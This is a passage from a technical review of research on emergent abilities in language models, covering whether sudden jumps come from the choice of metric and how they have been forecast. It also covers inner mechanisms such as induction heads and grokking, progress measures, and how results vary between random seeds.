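They first tested arithmetic in four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped at the largest size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. If the right answer is 7413 and the model outputs 7423, the answer scores zero on exact match, although one change would correct it. Under token edit distance, the models improved steadily with size.

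With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the scoring and the small tests produced the apparent jump in arithmetic ability. It is weaker evidence that progress was smooth at every size, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, leaving a wide range of sizes untested.

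The next test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used the same two metrics. If most did, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. A more direct test used tasks on which the performance of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when the tasks were rescored with the Brier score.

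BIG-Bench covers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, which gives close to 90,000 possible combinations. Some of these would probably show a jump through noise alone.

In the last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps deliberately in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any:

- Small networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.
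- Transformers classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy. A jump appeared when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly.
- A third kind of network, trained on handwritten digits, produced the same result under the same kind of scoring.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The paper says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's wording better than his statement.

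### When the exact answer is what matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written a year after the original paper, Wei replied that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help anyone who needs the sum.

This is a good reason to care about exact-match scores, but it is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of why they jump. Wei's other examples are evidence against that explanation. When models transcribed words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, even the loss on the correct answers had a large kink. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same scale as the strict metric. In these cases, the explanation's assumption of smooth underlying progress seems to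 be false.

Wei also considers whether the sudden jump comes from the way the graphs are drawn. They usually have a logarithmic scale for model size, so each step to the right multiplies the number of parameters. Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei thinks it is plausible that the curve would be smooth if developers trained models of every intermediate size, but says this would not solve the practical problem. A smooth curve can still have a long flat part, which gives no indication of when the rise will begin.

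In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Barak accepts the mathematics but draws a different conclusion. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly as that height nears one metre. Many useful tasks have a similar threshold. A long chain of reasoning works only if nearly every step is right, so a small improvement in each step can make a useless model useful.

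An athlete's progress towards clearing a hurdle can be measured by how high they jump, but Barak argues that researchers may not know which simpler abilities a complex task consists of until a model has solved it. So they could predict a future model's average loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

In some experiments, the jump remains even with a continuous metric, which is a stronger objection to the metric argument. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss, the average loss on the text used for training. Models with the same loss had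 nearly the same scores, even when they differed in size.

On eight tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths word problems in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This explains why a small model trained on a lot of text can have an ability that a larger but poorly trained model lacks.

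They rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the right answer also stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, which might look like hidden progress, but it was no better than a model could achieve by guessing. With four options, the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, and lower is better. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores

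(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

An overconfident model that always gives 0.7 to a random option and 0.1 to each of the other options has an average Brier score of 1.02. It can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that a jump remained under a metric based on probabilities, both on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. So on some multiple-choice tests, a continuous metric does not remove the jump. Du and colleagues scored their maths problems only by exact match, so the question is still open for those. The value 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides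 it into tokens.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. For each question they computed the share of probability that went to the right option c, out of all the options on offer:

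share = p(c) ÷ (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

score = −(1 − share)²

Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again as the computing power used in training increased. Scores on the hardest questions fell and later rose. These opposite trends roughly cancelled, so the average hardly moved until about the scale where the easy questions started improving for the second time, when it began to climb. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in five other sets of questions, from BIG-Bench.

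One hard question is where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave this answer an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but not how to handle negation will do worse here than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that such misleading patterns explain the initial decline on hard questions. They link the rise and fall on easy questions to *double descent*, in which a network's errors decrease, increase and decrease again as it grows.

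Grouping the questions by difficulty could itself account for part of the pattern. Wu and Lo judged a question's difficulty by the answers of the models below the threshold. If those models did badly on a question by chance, it would count as hard, and performance on it would then seem to improve in larger models. Judging difficulty with a separate set of models would avoid this.

Their results also give mixed support to the metric argument. Under their continuous score, the jump in performance disappeared on questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and arithmetic.

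### In-context learning as a common explanation

Lu and colleagues (2024) offered another explanation, which Krakauer and colleagues summarise. Larger models get predictably better at *in-context learning*, the use of examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on written instructions, also makes larger models better at following prompts. Many apparently separate abilities might then be one general skill applied to different tests.

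This would explain why unrelated tasks can improve at a similar scale, especially in the 2022 experiments, most of which put examples in the prompt. The improvements would still be real, because a model that can learn a task from two examples can do something a smaller model cannot. The explanation also leaves open how in-context learning forms inside a network, which researchers have studied by following specific attention heads during training.

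### Sharp and unpredictable are different properties

Much of the argument conflates sharpness with unpredictability. An ability is *sharp* if performance rises a lot over a small range of scale, and *unpredictable* if nobody could have forecast the rise from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues treat both as defining properties of emergence, but an ability can have either one without the other.

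The exact-match rate on a ten-token answer rises sharply with scale, but under these assumptions the rise can be predicted from the loss. The probability of getting each token right is p = exp(−loss), so the exact-match rate is exp(−10 × loss). Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69 per answer token and a model ten times larger has a loss of 0.36. Their exact-match rates are about 0.001 and 0.03, so on a small test both might seem unable to do the task. If the loss keeps falling by the same proportion, the next two tenfold increases in size bring it to about 0.18 and 0.09, and the forecast exact-match rates are 0.16 and 0.39. The first two exact-match rates alone would give little reason to expect this increase.

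A gradual change can also be unpredictable. On Wu and Lo's hard questions, models slowly got worse with scale before they slowly got better, so a straight line through the early results would have wrongly predicted further decline.

The 2023 experiments deal mainly with how sharply scores rise as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed the curve for existing models, but they did not use small models to forecast the scores of larger ones. In a post, Wei similarly objects that nobody had used softer metrics to predict exact-match scores. Wei contrasts this with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss on some tests, which was based on models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

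### Attempts to forecast abilities

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still performs at chance. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning such models on the task makes the ability appear at a weaker level of model, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point further. They used the trend to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They described performance with a line that is flat and then rises:

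performance = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the level of chance and A the slope of the rise. E is the pre-training loss at which the rise begins. When they fine-tuned on D examples, this point moved according to

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

They estimated k, a and C from many fine-tuning runs. To forecast E for a model without fine-tuning, they then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

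To test the method, they used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They made the forecasts with the 3-billion-parameter version, which was at or near chance on all four tasks, and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld more of the checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Task | How much more training compute the first successful model needed |
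|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

These margins are useful but small. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, but the smaller models already had those abilities to some degree. The forecasts were also not completely stable, as one forecast on GSM8K failed although another based on less information had succeeded.

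Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, all three versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored 0.16 percent or less. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta trained a larger version on the same text. The largest existing version had 70 billion parameters, and the expected difference in loss between the two sizes was only about 0.15. A prediction that is off by 0.1 in loss, which counts as a success in their tests, could therefore be far off in model size.

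They do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that further training would have produced anyway, or bring out an ability that the small model already had but did not use when prompted. If it brings out an existing ability, the jump in prompted scores depends partly on how researchers test for that ability.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how scores on multiple-choice tests become unpredictable. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated the correlation between score and training compute for each question. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always gave a better score. They first used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, out of everything it might have written. With this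 score, about 90 percent of the questions in ARC Challenge, a school science test, had a correlation above 0.75.

The next step in scoring divides the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options. After this step, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to a right-or-wrong score reduced the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

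Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.6. A forecast of the right answer's probability cannot distinguish these cases. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because whether a change in a wrong option's probability matters depends on how close it is to the right answer's.

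This may also explain why the loss can improve while scores stay at chance. If a model is learning to reply with one of four letters, and the probability of each letter rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the loss on the right answer falls considerably. But the right letter's share of the four letters' combined probability stays at 0.25, so the model is no better at distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones.

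The result qualifies the 2023 argument, which presented the Brier score as a way to obtain smooth, predictable curves. A continuous metric can still be hard to forecast. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question, but they have not shown that this works.

Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two forecasts. On three sets of questions, their combined forecast predicted the rise better than the standard method, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the overall accuracy. But they identified the threshold by eye from the full results and chose the types of curve to match shapes they had already seen, so they used information that someone with only the smaller models would not have.

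A broader survey suggests that success on a few tasks is not grounds for much confidence. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reviewed results from two large collections of trained models. In most cases it found no predictable relationship between loss and task performance, even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stayed the same. Performance sometimes jumped, sometimes fell before rising and sometimes followed no trend. Where the relationship was predictable, changing the text or experimental details could alter it.

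This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform alike, because those models all learned from the same text. But it means a curve from one developer's models may not apply to another's. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and better ways of measuring performance may make more tasks predictable.

### How to check a claim of emergence

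A researcher who finds that only the largest model in a family can do a task could test the claim as follows.

1. **Record the search.** Note how many tasks, metrics and model families the team examined before finding the jump, and repeat the result on new questions. If it doesn't recur, it was probably noise.
2. **Make the test large enough.** If a model succeeds with probability r, about 3 ÷ r questions give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. For a rate of 0.001, that is 3,000 questions. If small models succeed occasionally, the ability was not absent.
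3. **Rescore the same outputs.** For long answers, count the wrong tokens and measure the loss. For multiple-choice questions, record the probability of every option, and compare each metric with what guessing would achieve. A steady rise above that level points to the original metric as the cause of the jump.
4. **Add intermediate models.** Include checkpoints from training, and plot the scores against pre-training loss as well as size. This shows whether the ability depends on size in particular or on how well a model has learned its training text.
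5. **Separate easy questions from hard ones.** Use other models to judge the difficulty. Opposite trends in the two groups would mean that the flat average concealed changes that had already begun.
6. **Vary the way of asking.** Try the small models with more examples in the prompt and after some fine-tuning. If a little fine-tuning is enough, the smaller models may have had much of the ability already.
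7. **Forecast the result.** Set the larger models aside, choose the method of forecasting without looking at their scores, and predict where the rise will begin. A successful forecast shows that the ability was predictable, however sharp the rise.
8. **Retrain and look inside.** Repeat the training with other seeds where the cost allows, and compare the network's internal mechanisms before and after the rise. Without a change in internal organisation, the ability may be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense but not in Krakauer and colleagues'.

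## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

Comparing finished models can show that one adds correctly and another doesn't, but not how the ability arose. The two may differ tenfold in size, with no models of intermediate size to compare, and in almost every parameter. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during a single training run, so the design and training text stay the same and only the amount of training changes. If the checkpoints are frequent enough, researchers can see which components formed just before an ability appeared and which were there long before.

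Researchers can also intervene while a component is forming. Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a component in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that stage. To show that the ability developed because the component did, researchers have to hasten, delay or prevent the component's formation and check whether the ability then appears earlier, later or not at all. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this kind of research to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy.

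A network's internal directions drift during training, so a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Researchers can get around this problem if they define each component by what it does on a fixed test, which they can repeat at every checkpoint.

### Induction heads

The best-known case is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. If A is the token "Mrs" and B is the first token of "Dursley", the input so far has the form A B … A, and the model must predict the next token.

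1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token into B's residual stream. The stream now contains the information that this token is B and that A came before it.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer compares the current token with the information at each earlier position about the token before it. B's position matches, so it gets most of the attention.
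3. The same head copies B into the current stream, which raises the score of B as the next token.

The head in steps 2 and 3 is an *induction head*. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it applies a rule rather than recalling memorised pairs. In a standard transformer, this requires at least two layers, because the earlier head has to write to B's stream before the induction head reads it.

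Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed these heads through the training of 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by showing the models random tokens and then repeating them. Knowledge of English is no help with such a sequence. They also measured how much each model gained from having more text to read:

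gain = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

This is a broad measure of in-context learning because it covers any use of earlier text, not only worked examples in a prompt. The gain was below 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

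In the large models, the rise took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through. In the smaller models, it took place between 1 and 3 billion. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much from the extra text.

The metric argument can't explain this jump, because the loss is continuous and the result was similar when the researchers compared other token positions. The change also caused a visible bump in the training loss, an average in which the effects of most new abilities would be far too small to see.

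Changes in how well the models predicted single tokens support the same conclusion. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would produce that mistake, unlike a general improvement in language skills.

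### From timing to cause

Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that networks might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, and that induction heads could be just one of several results. They therefore changed the design of the network so that induction heads could form more easily. When a head decides where to attend, it compares the current token with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. In the modified network, each key also includes some of the key before it:

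key(j) new = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1, during training. The key at B now contains information about A without an earlier head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The researchers also disabled heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning. They also clearly contributed in small models with MLPs, but there the heads' contributions don't simply add up, because MLPs can process the heads' output. Olsson and colleagues did not disable heads in their large models. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

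| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and known mechanism |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

Later work has supplied some of the missing ablations. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. The results show that induction heads are necessary for that task, which is close to the one that defines them, but not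 what share of in-context learning on ordinary text depends on them.

There is some evidence that the heads do more than copy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped with made-up lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often such heads behave this way.

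The mechanism may also change after the jump. Barez and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that some induction heads later turn into a different kind of head, which represents the task itself and comes to dominate learning from examples in a prompt. A gain that stays at 0.4 for the rest of training could therefore depend on different components at different times.

The timing of the jump is partly predictable in simple cases. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training could move its parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the input length.

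### Grokking

Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic problems. The networks learned the training examples early but failed on new ones. After a long period with no visible progress, they began to answer the new problems correctly. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected it was peculiar to transformers until others found it in different kinds of network.

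Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that small transformers learn for one such problem, modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

The network treats addition as rotation around a circle, like the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models. On the clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 becomes 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can represent each number a by the cosine and sine of its angle θ(a), and combine two numbers with a standard identity:

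cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) · cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) · sin θ(b)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network can then score every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others.

With one circle, the answers next to the right one score almost as well, since an error of one hour gives cos 30° = 0.87. The network therefore uses several circles that each turn by a different angle per hour. If a second circle turns 150 degrees per hour, an error of one hour scores −0.87 on that circle, so the total is 0, against 2 for the right answer. The highest-scoring wrong answer totals 1 across both circles. These rates of turning are called *frequencies*, and the ones a trained network relies on are its key frequencies.

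Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the network's activations and parameters, and by removing frequencies to see what failed. The network's method comes close to what Krakauer and colleagues want to call emergence, since it replaces a table of sums with a few rotations.

### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the checkpoints and see when it had formed. They used *progress measures*, which are quantities that track a mechanism continuously, even while the behaviour it will support has not changed. The lecture slides *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describe two of them. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain, and *excluded loss* is its loss without them. The measures divide training into three phases:

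- *Memorisation*: the network learns the answers to the training problems, and its loss on new problems stays high.
- *Circuit formation*: restricted loss starts to fall, so the key frequencies alone give better and better answers. Excluded loss rises, because the network now relies on those frequencies and does worse without them. Performance on new problems has still not improved.
- *Cleanup*: the network loses its memorised answers. Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss continues to fall, and loss on new problems drops suddenly.

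The jump comes late because the memorising components still influence the output while the circuit is forming. Suppose that, on a new problem, they give a wrong answer a score of 5, while the circuit's score for the right answer grows steadily from 1 to 9. If these are the only two possible answers, softmax gives the right one a probability of 0.02 at the start and 0.98 at the end, and most of the increase occurs as its score goes from 3 to 7. Removing the memorising components makes the probability rise faster.

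Test accuracy rises sharply and test loss also falls sharply, so the researchers had to measure the mechanism itself to see the gradual change. Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric such as loss would not have revealed it.

Varma and colleagues (2023), cited by Barez and colleagues, explained why the network switches methods. The general method can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters, which weight decay favours. Their theory predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising when trained further on a smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops partway. These successful predictions are good evidence that competition between two mechanisms causes grokking in these networks.

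They are much weaker evidence about language models, which typically train on far more data, with each passage repeated far fewer times. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale training.

### How steps can add up to a smooth curve

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. In the *quantisation model* that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns many separate skills, each one abruptly. Because some skills are needed much more often than others, the network learns them at different times, and the total loss falls smoothly.

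A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that every token requires exactly one skill, and that the loss on the token is 1 before the network has learned the skill and 0 afterwards. The k-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens equal to

share(k) = 1 ÷ (k(k + 1))

If the network learns a skill after 1,000 examples of it, training goes like this:

| Skill | Share of tokens | Tokens read before the network learns it | Fall in average loss | Average loss afterwards |
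|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 6,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3rd | 1/12 | 12,000 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1/110 | 110,000 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 100th | 1/10,100 | 10.1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

After n skills the average loss is 1/(n + 1). The first few drops would be visible, but learning the hundredth skill reduces the average by only about 1 percent, even though the loss on the tokens that need that skill falls from 1 to 0 at once. The same calculation applies to model size if larger models can learn more skills, so overall performance can improve smoothly with scale while particular abilities improve suddenly.

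The model shows that this is possible, but it doesn't establish that real networks learn this way. Some direct evidence comes from Chang and colleagues (2024), whom Barez and colleagues cite. They tracked a language model's loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs, and found that the loss on particular tokens rose and fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs.

### Searching for hidden breakthroughs

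Following single tokens is not enough if a token requires several skills, because its loss is then a sum of several steps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the steps. Their method, POLCA, divides up the loss by example and also by the direction in which training moves the parameters. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one example, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. For one training step,

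change in loss ≈ sum over directions b of (b·g) × (b·step)

The researchers add a correction for curvature. They choose the directions where the loss has the sharpest curvature and discard those that don't reduce the average loss over training. Along each remaining direction, they then group examples whose share of the loss changed in similar ways at similar times.

They first tested the method on a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters, trained to add three-digit numbers. In 257 + 168, the last digits add up to 15, so the network has to carry a 1 into the tens. They wanted to know whether the method would find carrying as a separate skill without their specifying it in advance. The table compares the method with simpler ones. The middle column gives the largest share of carries in any group, and the last gives the share of groups with a "hidden breakthrough", a breakthrough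 that occurred after the ordinary loss had levelled off.

| How the researchers grouped the examples | Largest share of carries | Groups with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| By the loss | 51% | 0% |
| By changes in the loss | 52% | 0% |
| By the effect of single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| By POLCA | 97% | 36% |

POLCA makes separate groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce one made up almost entirely of carries by chance. But a group with 90 percent carries already appeared along the second direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

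The figures for hidden breakthroughs are harder to interpret. The formula that dates a breakthrough picks the moment when the change in loss accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, even if the change is gentle, so the 36 percent figure is better evidence of when changes happened than of how sudden they were. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues show some curves with clear steps.

The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the model should predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels by reading examples, so the labels were partly a matter of judgement.

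A sudden drop in loss along one direction may not improve what the model can do. If movement along one direction suddenly lowers the loss on carries by 0.3 while movement along others raises it by 0.3, the model's answers are no better. In these experiments, the ordinary loss within the groups was often smooth. The method therefore finds candidates for sudden internal change, and researchers would still have to find the components responsible and disable them. The method would also be difficult to apply to large models because it needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

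### A reported phase transition in a small model

Researchers often call abrupt changes during training *phase transitions*, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer that learned to write Shakespeare-style text one character at a time. They trained it with five random seeds for 600 epochs (passes through the training data), generated text at each checkpoint and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

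Between epochs 230 and 250, several measures changed together in all five runs. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The training and validation losses stayed smooth. Hong and Hong conclude that the network reorganised internally, and that the change was not an artefact of the metric because it appeared in several continuous measures.

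Their measures don't support such a strong conclusion. They all come from the same generated text, and most depend on a right-or-wrong label for each word. The share of correct words can therefore jump while accuracy per character rises steadily, as with exact-match scores. The researchers also had the model choose its most probable character each time, so a small change in two probabilities could replace one word with another throughout the text.

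One of their main measures would change even without a sudden transition. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated

D = variance of the count ÷ average count

D started near 1 for correct words and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. Hong and Hong treat this reversal as a sign of reorganisation, but even a gradual increase in accuracy would cause it if each word were correct with probability q, independently of the others. The average count of correct words would then be 21q and the variance 21q(1 − q), so D would be 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones.

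This calculation does not explain why D for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 around the transition. The five runs also make it unlikely that the result depends on one lucky seed. But the loss fell smoothly while scores based on whole words jumped, as the metric argument predicts. A better test would track the probability of the right next character inside words and look for a change in the network's components. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they have not linked their measures to anything inside the network.

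### Sudden behaviour with gradual or sudden internal change

In grokking, behaviour changes suddenly after a mechanism has grown gradually, but in other cases the internal change also seems to be sudden. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, studied a model that learns by filling in missing words. During a sharp drop in the loss, the model formed attention patterns that follow the grammar of a sentence, and its scores on a grammar test improved afterwards. When the researchers suppressed these patterns during training, the improvement came later, which suggests that the model needed them to develop the ability.

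Induction heads are harder to classify. Olsson and colleagues measured abrupt changes in individual heads. However, Barez and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues (2024) saw many heads acquire induction-like behaviour gradually in controlled settings. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and together they still produced a sharp transition.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure a head. Olsson and colleagues recorded the share of attention that a head puts on the right earlier token, and softmax determines that share. Suppose there are 500 tokens to choose from and the right one's match score is higher than all the others by s. Its share of the attention is

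share = e^s ÷ (e^s + 499)

As the match score s rises from 3 to 6 to 9, the attention share rises from 4 to 45 to 94 percent. A match score that rose at a constant rate would therefore make the head appear to switch on. The metric argument applies to internal measurements as much as to test scores, so researchers should also track the match score before softmax.

How sudden a change looks also depends on the spacing of checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 for each large model, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. A change that took thousands of steps could fall between two checkpoints and look instantaneous.

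If a mechanism grows gradually for a long time before behaviour changes, a progress measure could warn developers while test scores are still flat. Barez and colleagues cite a possible example from Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved. But in nearly all such studies, researchers chose what to measure after examining the finished mechanism, then applied the measure to earlier checkpoints. To give developers a warning, they would have to choose the measure before knowing what was going to form.

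## What varies by chance between training runs

Most graphs of ability against model size show only one training run at each size, because repeating the training of a large model is so expensive. If results vary between runs, a jump in such a graph may appear at the wrong size. Small models are cheap enough to train hundreds of times, so researchers have used them to measure how much the random seed affects the results.

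### Two groups of runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of length up to 30 and was tested at length 60. For addition, the training lengths went up to 35 and the test length was 40. At each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

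At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sequences and one that did badly, with few runs in between. A distribution with two peaks like this is called *bimodal*.

Suppose that successful runs score 90 percent on some test and the others stay at 25 percent. If a share q of the seeds succeeds, the average score is

90q + 25(1 − q) = 25 + 65q

The table shows what happens if q rises steadily over five model sizes. The last column applies to a developer who trains only one model of each size.

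| Model size | Share of seeds that succeed (q) | Average score | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 31.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 44.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 57.5 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 70.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 83.5 | 9% |

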